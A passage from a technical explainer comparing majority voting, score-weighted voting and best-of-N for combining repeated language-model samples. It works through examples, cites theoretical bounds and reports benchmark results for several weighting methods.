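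On a dataset of Yelp reviews, this raised the average error from 1.09 to 1.61 for a simple mean of the judges' scores, and from 1.02 to 1.40 for a majority vote. It halved the error, from 1.05 to 0.51, for a rule that weights judges by the main pattern of variation in their scores. On another dataset, Review-5K, all six rules improved. But on RewardBench 2, where the judges chose between responses, the accuracy of the rule that had gained most on Yelp fell from 59.5 to 54.7 percent.

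These panels rated items and did not vote on the final answers of repeated samples, so their effect sizes don't carry over. But a weighted vote also depends on the size of the scores, so lower calibration error is not enough reason to adopt a correction. The correction has to be tested with the voting rule that will use the scores.

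## Under what conditions does each rule choose the correct answer?

A vote over five samples depends partly on luck. As samples accumulate, each answer's share of them settles near a fixed value, and so does the average score of its samples. Let $\pi_a$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to a particular question, and let $\mu_a$ be the average score of the samples that give it. After $N$ samples, answer $a$ has about $N\pi_a$ votes, and their scores add up to about $N\pi_a\mu_a$. With enough samples, then:

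- Majority voting picks the answer with the largest $\pi_a$.
- Raw-score voting picks the answer with the largest $\pi_a\mu_a$.
- Best-of-N picks an answer that can reach the highest scores, however rarely the model gives it.

For other vote weights, the average weight takes the place of the average score.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove the first two statements in *Inference Scaling Laws*. As $N$ grows, the accuracy of majority voting on a benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the correct answer has the largest $\pi_a$. For raw-score voting, the limit is the share on which the correct answer has the largest $\pi_a\mu_a$. Their formula for raw-score voting sums probability times score over all solutions that end in a given answer, which gives $\pi_a\mu_a$.

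The proofs also show how quickly this happens. If the leading answer is ahead of a rival by $\delta$ and scores lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the rival is tied or ahead after $N$ samples is at most $e^{-N\delta^2/2}$. Halving the lead therefore quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee. For majority voting, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) multiplies this bound by the number of rival answers to cover all of them.

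As samples are added, the accuracy of either vote on a single question tends to 0 or 100 percent, so more samples help on some questions and hurt on others. Suppose a model always answers 60 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and gets each of the others right 37.5 percent of the time. A single sample is right 75 percent of the time, but the accuracy of majority voting falls towards 60 percent with more samples. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) classifies these accuracy curves for questions with two answers. Its examples all start at 75 percent, but one stays flat, another falls quickly, and another dips before recovering.

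### When the correct answer is outnumbered

Suppose the model gives the correct answer, B, in 30 percent of samples and a wrong answer, A, in 50 percent. The remaining samples all give different answers and get low scores. Samples that answer B score 0.8, and samples that answer A score 0.4.

Majority voting fails because the wrong answer, A, has a sampling probability of 0.50, while the correct answer, B, has 0.30. Its accuracy falls from 30 percent with one sample to about 24 percent with ten and about 1 percent with 100. Raw-score voting succeeds with enough samples because B's expected score per sample is 0.24, compared with 0.20 for A.

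That lead of 0.04 is small, so the vote needs many samples. The bound above guarantees 95 percent reliability against A only with about 3,700 samples. A direct calculation for these scores gives about 450, which is still more than most applications would draw.

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, prove a similar result for a different kind of score. They cut each solution off three quarters of the way through, have the model finish it again, and check whether it reaches the same answer. Let $r_C$ be the chance of getting the same answer again if the first one was correct, and $r_W$ the chance if it was wrong. With two possible answers, their weighted vote converges to the correct one if its frequency is above

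$$\frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

When the two attempts disagree, each answer gets the same partial vote, so those votes cancel. Only repeated answers affect the result, and the correct answer wins if its frequency times $r_C$ exceeds the wrong answer's frequency times $r_W$.

On a set of hard science problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66.0 percent of its correct answers and 22.3 percent of its wrong ones. These rates give a threshold of 25 percent, compared with 50 percent for majority voting. For a smaller model, Nemotron2-9B, rates of 45.0 and 37.5 percent give a threshold of 45 percent. These thresholds are rough guides, because the rates are averages over many problems and the theorem covers only questions with two answers.

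With more than two answers, raw-score voting can fail where majority voting succeeds, even if correct samples score higher on average than incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues remark informally that weighted voting has a higher accuracy limit than majority voting if the reward model meets that condition. On a question with two answers, the condition does ensure that raw-score voting succeeds wherever majority voting does. But suppose 40 percent of samples give the correct answer and score 0.6, 30 percent give the same wrong answer and score 0.9, and the other 30 percent each give a different wrong answer and score 0.1. Incorrect samples average only 0.5, yet the most common wrong answer wins the raw-score vote by 0.27 to 0.24, while majority voting chooses the correct answer. Raw-score voting requires the correct answer to have a higher total score than each wrong answer, and the average over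 all incorrect samples can be low even when one wrong answer has a high total.

### A few wrong samples with the highest scores

If 1 percent of A's samples in the first example (0.5 percent of all samples) scored 0.9 instead of 0.4, they would outscore every correct sample. Best-of-N would then choose the wrong answer whenever its N samples included one of them.

| Samples | Chance of meeting a 0.9 | Best-of-N correct | Raw-score voting correct |
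|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 92% | 57% |
| 100 | 39% | 61% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 99% |

Best-of-N chooses the correct answer if at least one sample is correct and none is misleading, which has probability $0.995^N - 0.695^N$. This peaks at 93 percent with 12 samples. Extra samples mainly raise the chance of finding a correct solution until that point, after which they mainly raise the chance of finding a wrong one with a score of 0.9. Montgomery and colleagues call this a long-tail vulnerability.

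The misleading samples hardly affect the raw-score vote. They raise A's average score from 0.4 to 0.405, so B still leads by 0.24 to 0.2025. With ten samples, the vote is less accurate than best-of-N because B's lead is small, but it overtakes best-of-N at around 65 samples.

Ranking quality is a poor predictor of this failure. In this example, a correct sample outscores an incorrect one in 99.3 percent of pairs, yet best-of-1,000 is almost always wrong. This is because ranking quality averages over all pairs, while best-of-N with many samples depends on the few highest-scoring ones.

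### What limits best-of-N?

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact accuracy of best-of-N for scores sorted into bins. As $N$ grows, this accuracy approaches the share of samples in the highest occupied bin that are correct. In the example, that bin holds only wrong samples, so the limit is zero. If 2 percent of all samples were correct and had the top score, and 1 percent were wrong and had the top score, the limit would be two thirds. Best-of-N's accuracy on a single question can therefore approach a value between 0 and 100 percent, while the accuracy of a vote with a clear leader approaches either 0 or 100 percent.

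Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, describe the same limit using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For every possible score threshold, this curve plots the share of correct samples that pass against the share of incorrect samples that pass. The strictest thresholds are at the lower left, where almost nothing passes. If the curve starts at zero with slope $L$ and the model is right with probability $\pi$, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

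$$\frac{L\,\pi}{L\,\pi + (1-\pi)}$$

The slope $L$ measures how much more often correct samples reach the very top scores than incorrect ones. If $L$ is 10 and the model is right 30 percent of the time, the limit is 81 percent. If the model is right only 5 percent of the time, the same verifier gives a limit of 34 percent. In the example with the misleading samples, $L$ is zero.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that more samples can't make best-of-N less accurate on a question if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. The slope measures how strongly a score favours correctness, so accuracy can fall only if some higher scores are weaker evidence of correctness than some lower ones. Sampling until a solution passes a strict threshold doesn't avoid this problem, because its accuracy has the same limit as best-of-N's.

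A test with few samples can't reveal the accuracy that best-of-N approaches as N grows. Removing the misleading samples would raise best-of-10 accuracy from 92 to 97 percent, but it would raise best-of-1,000 accuracy by more than 99 points. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that if a verifier's limit is below 100 percent, other verifiers can match its accuracy as closely as we like up to any chosen number of samples and still have limits of zero or 100 percent. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers had almost the same best-of-N accuracy with up to three samples and then diverged.

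Best-of-N can choose a bad response even when the average error in the scores is small. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that, in a worst-case construction, the loss from best-of-N can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error. The construction gives a bad response a probability of at least $3/N$, so $N$ samples include it at least 95 percent of the time. Because the response is rare, a large error in its score adds little to the average. Drawing more samples can turn up even rarer responses.

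The same risk arises when a verifier only accepts or rejects solutions. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this with easy and hard tasks. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct solution and 10 percent of wrong ones, while the generator is right 80 percent of the time on easy tasks and 5 percent on hard ones. An accepted solution is then right 98 percent of the time on an easy task but only 34 percent on a hard one. Easy tasks usually produce an accepted solution quickly, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where most accepted solutions are wrong. If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, stopping early can be better.

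Top scores can also be more reliable on one benchmark than on another. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines several weak verifiers into one score, on solutions from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The top-scoring solution was correct 86 to 93 percent of the time on MATH-500, but only about 43 percent of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA, choosing at random among solutions that passed a single check by a language model was more accurate (46 to 49 percent).

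### When the correct answer is rare

Best-of-N does better when the correct answer is rare but the verifier scores it highly. Suppose 5 percent of samples give the correct answer and score 0.95 each, 60 percent give the same wrong answer, and the other 35 percent each give a different wrong answer. Every wrong sample scores 0.3.

In a vote over many samples, weighted by raw score, the common wrong answer beats the correct one by 0.18 to 0.0475. Correct samples score more than three times as high, but the common wrong answer appears twelve times as often. Best-of-N returns the correct answer if at least one sample contains it.

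Subtracting an offset of 0.35 from every score rescues the vote. Each correct sample then weighs 0.6 and each wrong one −0.05, so the correct answer wins by 0.03 to −0.03. In this example, the vote now succeeds whenever there is at least one correct sample, just like best-of-N:

| Samples | Best-of-N correct | Raw-score voting correct | With an offset of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 19% | 19% |
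| 10 | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | Almost never | 99% |

With four samples, raw-score voting does as well as best-of-N because one correct sample scores 0.95, while three wrong ones total only 0.9. With five samples, four wrong ones can total 1.2 and outvote the correct one. Adding more samples then makes raw-score voting worse, even though it makes the set more likely to include a correct solution.

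In this example, any offset between about 0.24 and 0.95 selects the correct answer in a large vote, because it removes enough of the wrong answer's total without making the correct answer's total negative. Real scores overlap more than these, so choosing an offset is harder.

Using the average score instead of the sum would also help the rare answer, but an answer with a single lucky sample could then win. Pessimistic verification, which Montgomery and colleagues tested, reduces this risk by subtracting a penalty from each answer's average score:

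$$\bar s_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5. With 100 samples, of which five are correct and 60 give the common wrong answer, the correct answer wins by 0.57 to 0.26. As the number of samples grows, however, the penalty shrinks towards zero for any answer with a fixed share of them, so the rule eventually chooses the answer with the highest average score. A wrong answer with 0.5 percent of the samples and an average score of 0.9 would lose to a correct answer with 30 percent and an average of 0.8 in a typical set of 1,000 samples, but it would win in a typical set of 10,000.

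### Does a perfect ranking guarantee the right answer?

If every correct sample for a question outscores every incorrect one, best-of-N is right whenever at least one sample is correct. If samples are independent and each is correct with probability $\pi$, the chance of that is $1-(1-\pi)^N$, which approaches 100 percent as $N$ grows for any question the model sometimes answers correctly.

A perfect ranking does not guarantee that raw-score voting chooses the correct answer. Suppose one correct sample scores 0.6 and four samples that agree on a wrong answer score 0.5 each. The ranking is perfect, but the wrong answer wins by 2.0 to 0.6. More samples in the same proportions don't help, because both totals grow at the same rate. By the ratio rule, the correct sample would have to score more than four times as high as each wrong one.

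*Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that weighted voting can keep failing at large $N$ even if the reward model is exact. Its hard case has several bad answers, each more common than the best one. The theorem compares the vote weights for rewards of 1 and 1/2, because their ratio affects which answer wins. For example, if the best answer has 20 percent of samples and a reward of 1, and a worse answer has 45 percent and a reward of 1/2, raw-score voting picks the worse one by 0.225 to 0.20. Wrong answers that scored zero could never beat a correct answer with a positive score, so this failure occurs only when wrong answers earn some credit, as they do with most verifiers.

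### With only two or three samples

With two samples, raw-score voting and best-of-N always choose the same answer, apart from ties. If the samples agree, there is only one answer to choose. If they disagree, each answer's total is the score of its only sample, so both rules choose the answer with the higher score. The same is true of any vote weight that increases with the score.

The sizes of the scores don't matter here, only which sample scores higher. If the ranking quality on the question is $Q$, Dorner and colleagues show that best-of-2 has an accuracy of

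$$\pi^2 + 2\pi(1-\pi)\,Q$$

With two samples, both are correct with probability $\pi^2$, and exactly one is correct with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$. Choosing the higher-scored sample therefore has accuracy $\pi^2 + 2\pi(1-\pi)q$, where the ranking quality $q$ is the probability that the verifier scores a correct sample above an incorrect one. For a model that is right 30 percent of the time, a ranking quality of 0.75 gives 40.5 percent. A raw-score vote has the same accuracy because it makes the same choice when there are only two samples. Majority voting stays at 30 percent because it has to break every disagreement at random.

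Best-of-N and raw-score voting can choose different answers once there are at least three samples. Suppose two samples agree and score 0.5 and 0.4, while a third gives a different answer and scores 0.8. Best-of-N picks the third sample's answer, but raw-score voting picks the pair's answer because their scores sum to 0.9. If all three scores are above 0.5 and at most 1, any two samples that agree win the raw-score vote. If all three answers differ, both rules pick the same answer.

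### Which rule suits which question?

The table applies to one question at a time. "Reliable" means the samples with the highest scores are correct, and "ahead on the product" means the correct answer has the largest product of frequency and average score. A user can't tell from the samples alone which row describes a new question, but can use labelled questions to see how common each row is.

| Frequency of the correct answer | Top scores | Number of samples | What works |
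|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Reliable or not | Many | Majority voting; also raw-score voting if the correct answer is ahead on the product |
| Outnumbered, but ahead on the product | Reliable | Many | Raw-score voting and best-of-N |
| Outnumbered, but ahead on the product | Reliable with rare exceptions | About ten | Best-of-N is usually right; raw-score voting may still be close to chance |
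| Outnumbered, but ahead on the product | Reliable with rare exceptions | Hundreds or more | Raw-score voting; best-of-N gets worse |
| Rare and behind on the product | Reliable | Enough to include a correct one | Best-of-N, or a vote with a suitable offset |
| Rare and behind on the product | Unreliable | Many | None of the three rules |
| Any | Any | Two | Raw-score voting and best-of-N give the same answer |

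## How can raw scores be turned into better vote weights?

Raw-score voting adds up a verifier's scores unchanged. Transforming the scores before adding them, or combining them in another way, often works better. Some of the methods below need labelled questions (ones with known answers) to set a parameter. Others need no labels, but their built-in constants still determine how much the scores count.

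### Subtracting a fitted offset

The simplest change is to subtract a constant. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* tests a linear and a logit version, both with one parameter $b$:

$$w_i = s_i - b \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_i = \text{logit}(s_i) - \text{logit}(b)$$

In both versions, a sample that scores below $b$ counts against its answer. The linear version preserves the gaps between scores, while the logit version stretches gaps near 0 and 1, as the theoretical weight does. The constant $-\text{logit}(b)$ replaces all the terms in that weight that don't depend on the score, so the logit version doesn't require knowing the number of possible answers.

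Kuang and colleagues choose $b$ by grid search. They run the vote on labelled questions with many values of $b$ and keep the value that gets the most questions right. Two questions are enough to show how this works:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Linear $b$ that works | Logit $b$ that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 samples at 0.8 | 4 samples at 0.5 | Above 0.2 | Above 0.2 |
| 2 | 5 samples at 0.6 | 2 samples at 0.9 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.31 |

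Raw-score voting gets the first question wrong, by 2.0 to 1.6, and the second right. Either version gets both right with $b$ at 0.3.

A labelled question helps the search only if some values of $b$ give the right answer and others don't. If all the samples agree, or none is correct, every value of $b$ does equally well. A set of 100 questions may therefore contain only a few useful ones, and many values of $b$ will tie. Kuang and colleagues used 1,000 questions from MATH with 32 samples each, and 100 from MATH500 with 112 samples each. Larger sets improved accuracy further.

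The best $b$ was above zero for every language model tested. It varied between models, but for each model it was similar in the linear and logit versions. Changing the subject seems to matter less than changing the model. When $b$ was fitted on 50 labeled questions from one of 11 subjects and applied to the others, the logit version beat raw-score voting on average, whichever subject was used for fitting.

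But one offset can't suit every question, because of the question-wide shifts in scores described earlier. The logit version also needs clipping, as other log-odds weights do.

### Estimating the weight from labelled scores

Kuang and colleagues also tried to estimate the theoretical weight directly. This requires knowing how often correct and incorrect samples get each score. They used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each labelled score and adds the bumps into a smooth curve. Bumps near 0 or 1 would spill over the ends of the scale, so they converted the scores to log-odds first:

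$$\hat f_c(s) = \frac{1}{n_c\,h}\sum_{i\in D_c} K\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)-\text{logit}(s_i)}{h}\right)$$

Here $D_1$ contains the correct labelled samples and $D_0$ the incorrect ones, $n_c$ is the number of samples in $D_c$, $K$ is the shape of the bump and $h$ its width. The weight is then

$$w_i = \log\frac{\hat f_1(s_i)}{\hat f_0(s_i)} + \log\frac{\hat q\,(m-1)}{1-\hat q}$$

where $m$ is the number of possible answers and $\hat q$ estimates the model's accuracy on the question. To get $\hat q$ without the answer, they use the labelled set to convert PRM scores into probabilities, then average these over the question's samples.

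This method learns a new weight for every score, and the weight doesn't have to rise with the score. Unlike an offset, it can correct a verifier whose highest scores are less reliable than slightly lower ones.

The density estimate is fragile where there are few labelled scores. Suppose it places a bell curve of width 0.5, in log-odds, on each labelled score, and the labelled set has equal numbers of correct and incorrect samples. The highest correct score is 0.982 and the highest incorrect score is 0.953. If we count only the nearest sample of each kind, a new sample at 0.993 gets a log-likelihood ratio of about 6. Adding one incorrect labelled sample at 0.989 would change that ratio to about −1.5.

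In most tests, the density method did worse than the simple offsets. Kuang and colleagues found that the best curve varied widely between questions and the average error in $\hat q$ was above 0.2 for most PRMs. If the model is right 30 percent of the time and $\hat q$ is 0.5, every vote's weight is 0.85 too high, which favours the larger groups. They also trained a model to predict a separate curve for each question, but it had difficulty fitting the data and generalizing.

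The method may also count a question's difficulty twice. Correct samples come mostly from easy questions, where scores tend to be high, so curves fitted to a pool of questions partly measure difficulty, which the estimate $\hat q$ then counts again.

### Voting by rank

Rank-based voting can also be tuned. Kang and colleagues do this in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025). Self-certainty is a confidence score computed from the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens as it writes. They rank the $N$ samples by this score, with the highest at rank 1, and give the sample at rank $r_i$ the weight

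$$w_i = (N - r_i + 1)^p$$

With $p = 1$ this is the Borda vote described earlier.

Borda voting still requires choosing how much more one vote should count than another, which the exponent $p$ sets. At $p = 0$ the rule is majority voting. In the example with three samples for A at 0.5 and two for B at 0.8, A wins if $p$ is below about 0.47 and B wins above that. Kang and colleagues tested values from 0.3 to 2.0, a range that includes both outcomes. The ranking doesn't determine which $p$ to use, so choosing it well requires labelled questions. Kang and colleagues report the best performance for Borda voting with the optimal $p$, and someone who has to guess $p$ may do worse.

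As $p$ increases, the vote slowly approaches best-of-N. With 32 samples, $p$ must exceed about 21 before the top-ranked sample outweighs all the others combined.

Rank-based voting works worst when the verifier can't distinguish the samples. If 32 samples score between 0.700 and 0.701, raw-score voting is almost the same as majority voting, which is sensible. The Borda count still gives the top sample 32 times the weight of the bottom one. If the order is random, these weights overturn a 17-to-15 majority about 25% of the time, but a 20-to-12 majority only about 0.5% of the time.

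### What rank-based votes reveal about raw scores

*Compare to Correct* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies several rules to the same samples, so its results help show whether the problem is the order of the scores or their size. The table gives percent accuracy and the reported spreads for Qwen3-1.7B with 32 samples per question. DeepConf is another confidence score based on token probabilities.

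| Rule | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 69.5 ± 2.0 | 44.4 ± 0.5 |
| Raw-score voting, DeepConf | 70.0 ± 1.5 | 44.2 ± 0.8 |
| Raw-score voting, self-certainty | 70.3 ± 1.8 | 44.2 ± 0.8 |
| Borda vote, self-certainty | 73.3 ± 1.5 | 43.7 ± 2.3 |
| Best-of-N, self-certainty | 60.7 ± 4.2 | 42.2 ± 0.3 |

On AIME24, weighting votes by self-certainty scores beat majority voting by 0.8 percentage points, while weighting them by points based on each score's rank (a Borda vote) beat it by 3.8. Both methods kept the scores in the same order, so the difference came from the sizes of the weights. But AIME24 has only 30 questions, so 3.8 percentage points is little more than one question. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the Borda vote was slightly below majority voting, by less than the spread in its own results.

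The pattern is more convincing across all three Qwen3 models in the comparison (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). On AIME24, AIME25, HMMT25 (another mathematics contest) and GPQA-Diamond, raw-score voting with self-certainty beat majority voting by an average of 0.4 points. The Borda vote beat it by an average of 2.1 points and did better in 11 of the 12 cases.

The gaps between self-certainty scores may contain information but be too small to affect a sum. Widening them with a tuned temperature, which helped other confidence scores, might work at least as well as ranking, but this comparison doesn't include it.

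### Comparing answers in pairs

Hua and colleagues propose their own rule, pairwise-guided logit adjustment (PGLA). It draws on the Condorcet principle from voting theory, which favours an option that beats every other option head to head. The option with the most first choices can fail this test. For example, if three of seven voters put A first but the other four prefer B to A, B beats A.

A sampled solution gives only one answer, so it doesn't show how the model would rank the others. PGLA compares scores instead. For answers $u$ and $v$, it takes every pair of samples with one from each group, and averages +1 if $u$'s sample scores higher, −1 if it scores lower and 0 for a tie:

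$$Y_{uv} = \frac{1}{n_u n_v}\sum_{i:\,a_i=u}\;\sum_{j:\,a_j=v} \text{sign}(s_i - s_j)$$

It then averages these results over all of $u$'s rivals, giving more weight to rivals with more votes. If $V_u$ is the answer's total in an ordinary vote, weighted or unweighted, its adjusted total is

$$V_u \, e^{c_u}, \qquad c_u = \sum_{v\neq u} \frac{V_v}{\sum_{k\neq u}V_k}\,Y_{uv}$$

In the example with three samples for A and two for B, every B sample outscores every A sample. B's total becomes $2e$, or 5.44, and A's becomes $3/e$, or 1.10.

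PGLA needs no labelled data, but it does involve a choice about how much the comparisons can change the vote. Its formula comes from an objective that rewards answers for winning comparisons and penalizes departures from the original vote. The two terms have equal weight, so $c_u$ always lies between −1 and 1, and the comparisons can overturn a vote ratio of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. Multiplying $c_u$ by 2 would raise that limit to about 55.

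The rule uses only the signs of the score differences, so scores of 0.51 and 0.50 have the same effect as scores of 0.99 and 0.01. It also doesn't adjust for small groups. A single sample that outscores seven others outvotes all seven combined, by 2.72 to 2.58. If the scores were random, this would happen in one out of eight such votes.

In the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, adding PGLA with self-certainty to majority voting raised accuracy to 74.0 ± 1.3 percent on AIME24 and 45.0 ± 0.5 percent on GPQA-Diamond. With DeepConf instead of self-certainty, accuracy reached 75.0 ± 1.7 percent and 46.7 ± 0.3 percent, respectively. Over the same 12 cases as before, PGLA with self-certainty beat majority voting by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 2.1 for the Borda vote.

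Hua and colleagues also tested PGLA with scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, multiplying together the step scores for each solution. PGLA's average accuracy across the models and three mathematics benchmarks was 35.5 percent, compared with 34.0 percent for raw-score voting. The gain was 2.2 points for InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B but less than half a point for DeepSeek-Math-RL-7B.

Another argument for the method comes from questions that majority voting got wrong even though at least one sample was right. In 70 to 92 percent of these cases, the correct answer lost or tied on votes but won the pairwise comparison. This range excludes questions that majority voting gets right, where the same comparisons can introduce errors, so the overall gain may be smaller than it suggests.

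### Discounting answers with few samples

The pessimistic rule described earlier subtracts a penalty of $\alpha \ln N/(n_a+1)$ from each answer's mean score. With $\alpha = 0$ the rule picks the answer with the highest mean score, and with a very large $\alpha$ it becomes majority voting. Montgomery and colleagues credit the rule to Shi and Jin, and chose $\alpha$ using 250 problems held out of training. With 4 to 32 samples from their largest model, accuracy peaked at an $\alpha$ of about 0.5. Shi and Jin had used 0.1, and Montgomery and colleagues think a smaller value makes sense for a stronger verifier.

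With 32 samples and $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.87 for a single sample, 0.35 for a group of four and 0.10 for a group of 16. A single sample can beat a group of 16 only if it scores at least 0.76 above the group's average. A group of 8 can beat a group of 16 if its average is 0.09 higher.

The rule keeps the differences between average scores. Adding a constant to every score shifts every average equally and can't change the winner, so the rule suits reward models without a fixed zero. Multiplying the scores can change the winner, because doubling them has the same effect as halving $\alpha$.

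Montgomery and colleagues tested the rule with a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters and 32 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The figures are accuracy in percent:

| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Raw-score voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
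| Pessimistic rule | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Raw-score voting beat majority voting on all four benchmarks, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. The pessimistic rule added at most 0.6 points over raw-score voting and was 0.1 points worse on AIME 2024. The 95 percent confidence intervals, between ±0.2 and ±0.6, come from redrawing samples for the same questions, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with other questions, and each year of AIME has only 30.

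The verifier scored 32 solutions in 1.7 seconds, while generating them took about 24 minutes. Because scoring adds so little time, even a gain of one or two points can be worthwhile.

*Trust, But Verify* discounts small groups in another way. Its training method, RISE, teaches a model both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions, and each judgement counts as 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected). If $k_a$ of the $n_a$ samples for an answer are accepted, the answer's total is

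$$n_a \cdot \frac{k_a + 2}{n_a + 4}$$

The fraction is a smoothed mean score. It is the mean we would get after adding two accepted and two rejected samples to the group, which pulls small groups towards 0.5. (In the formula as printed, the fraction covers all $N$ samples. That would make it the same for every answer and reduce the rule to majority voting, so the version here follows the paper's description of a mean score for each answer.)

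The added samples have a large effect when $N$ is small. Two rejected samples that agree beat one accepted sample, with a total of 0.67 to 0.60. With four samples, an answer with more samples than any other therefore always wins, and the verifier can only break ties. With eight samples, two accepted ones beat six rejected ones by 1.33 to 1.20. The total for rejected samples stays below 2, however many there are, so three accepted samples, with a total of 2.14, always beat them.

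The authors chose the constants by experiment. A prior of 0.5 is reasonable for a verifier that accepts about half the solutions, but it would penalize small groups heavily if the verifier accepted most of them. With four samples per problem, weighting the votes improved on majority voting by 0.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter one. If their code matches the formula above, the whole gain came from tied votes.

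### Scoring all the samples together

All these methods start with a verifier that scores each sample alone, and then use a fixed formula to combine the scores with the number of votes. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, by Kim, Jang and colleagues, trains a verifier to do both jobs. This multi-sequence verifier, or MSV, reads the language model's internal activations for all $N$ answers at once. It also receives the share of samples that agree with each answer. For each sample it produces a log-odds value $z_i$, and it then averages these values within each answer group:

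$$\tilde s_a = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} z_i\right)$$

The answer with the highest $\tilde s_a$ wins. The verifier's scores already account for agreement, so adding them up would count agreement twice. For example, if six samples share a score of 0.55 and three share a score of 0.60, the group of three wins, but a raw-score vote would pick the group of six by 3.3 to 1.8.

The scores depend on training with labelled solutions, and Kim and colleagues used a dataset of about 103,000 mathematics problems. To check whether the other samples helped, they also trained the same architecture on one sample at a time, and it did no better than a simple classifier on the same activations. With 64 samples, the full version cut the Brier score on AIME to about half the classifier's.

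MSV was also less affected by mistakes in grouping answers. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, Kim and colleagues used a coin toss instead of a program to decide whether two answers matched. Accuracy fell from 32.1 to 24.6 percent for a vote weighted by the classifier's scores, but only from 34.8 to 33.6 percent for MSV, which they had retrained with the faulty grouping.

Their results for ordinary weighted voting are less favourable than Montgomery and colleagues'. Majority voting was the worst method on every dataset, and weighted voting with a 7-billion-parameter PRM was worse than best-of-N with the same PRM. In one example, the classifier gave its highest score to the only correct solution, but it lost the vote because no other sample agreed. The solutions came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whereas Montgomery and colleagues used one with 32 billion. With a weaker model,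 the correct answer is probably rare on more questions, and best-of-N has the advantage on those.

MSV needs access to the language model's activations, which commercial services rarely provide. It was tested only on mathematics, and its advantage was consistent only with 16 or more samples. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of samples.

### Choosing weights in practice

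With a set of labelled questions, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Draw samples with the same language model, verifier and number of samples as in actual use. Keep all the samples for a question together when dividing the data into a fitting set and a test set.
2. Measure the accuracy of majority voting, best-of-N and raw-score voting on the fitting set. If best-of-N does much better than the votes, the correct answer is often rare, and a vote will need an offset or a high power.
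3. Fit one parameter at a time. Try the linear offset, the logit offset with clipped scores, the Borda exponent and the softmax temperature. If a range of values ties for the best accuracy, take one from the middle.
4. Compare the best fitted rule with raw-score voting on the test set, and count the questions on which they differ. Suppose the new rule corrects 12 answers and spoils 5 out of 500. Accuracy rises by 1.4 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 14 percent of the time if the rules were equally good.
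5. Repeat the fit after any change to the language model, the verifier or the way step scores are combined.

With fewer than about 100 labelled questions, fitting only one rule is safer, because one of several rules may score highest by luck. The density method and MSV need far more data.

If no labelled questions from the task are available, the next best option is to fit an offset on a public benchmark with known answers, using the same language model and verifier. The tests across subjects suggest such an offset can still help. If that isn't possible, the best voting method depends on the kind of score. For a verifier trained to predict correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, raw-score voting is a sensible default. For log-probabilities or rewards without a fixed zero, a Borda vote with $p = 1$ or PGLA avoids the need for one. For a score of unknown quality, majority voting with the scores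 as a tie-breaker carries the least risk.

Two checks on the weights can be done without labeled data. If the weighted vote almost never differs from majority voting, the scores are too close together to make much difference. If it almost always matches best-of-N, even when majority voting doesn't, a few samples are probably deciding the result.

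## What have head-to-head experiments found?

Published studies comparing the three rules have conflicting results. In some, weighted voting beats majority voting by several percentage points, while another found no reliable gain in 280 comparisons. The studies differ in where the scores come from, how many samples vote and how often the model is already right.

### Thirty-five pairs of language model and PRM

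*Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, by Kuang and colleagues, reports the broadest test of PRM-weighted votes. It combines seven PRMs with five language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two DeepSeek models).

The group tested its fitted weights on about 5,500 MATH questions, with 32 samples per question. The table gives percent accuracy for the five PRMs with detailed results, averaged over the five language models. The last column gives results for the vote that uses the log-odds of each score minus a fitted constant.

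| PRM | Best-of-N | Majority voting | Raw-score voting | Logit offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 52.7 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 58.3 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 58.9 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 65.3 | 59.2 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

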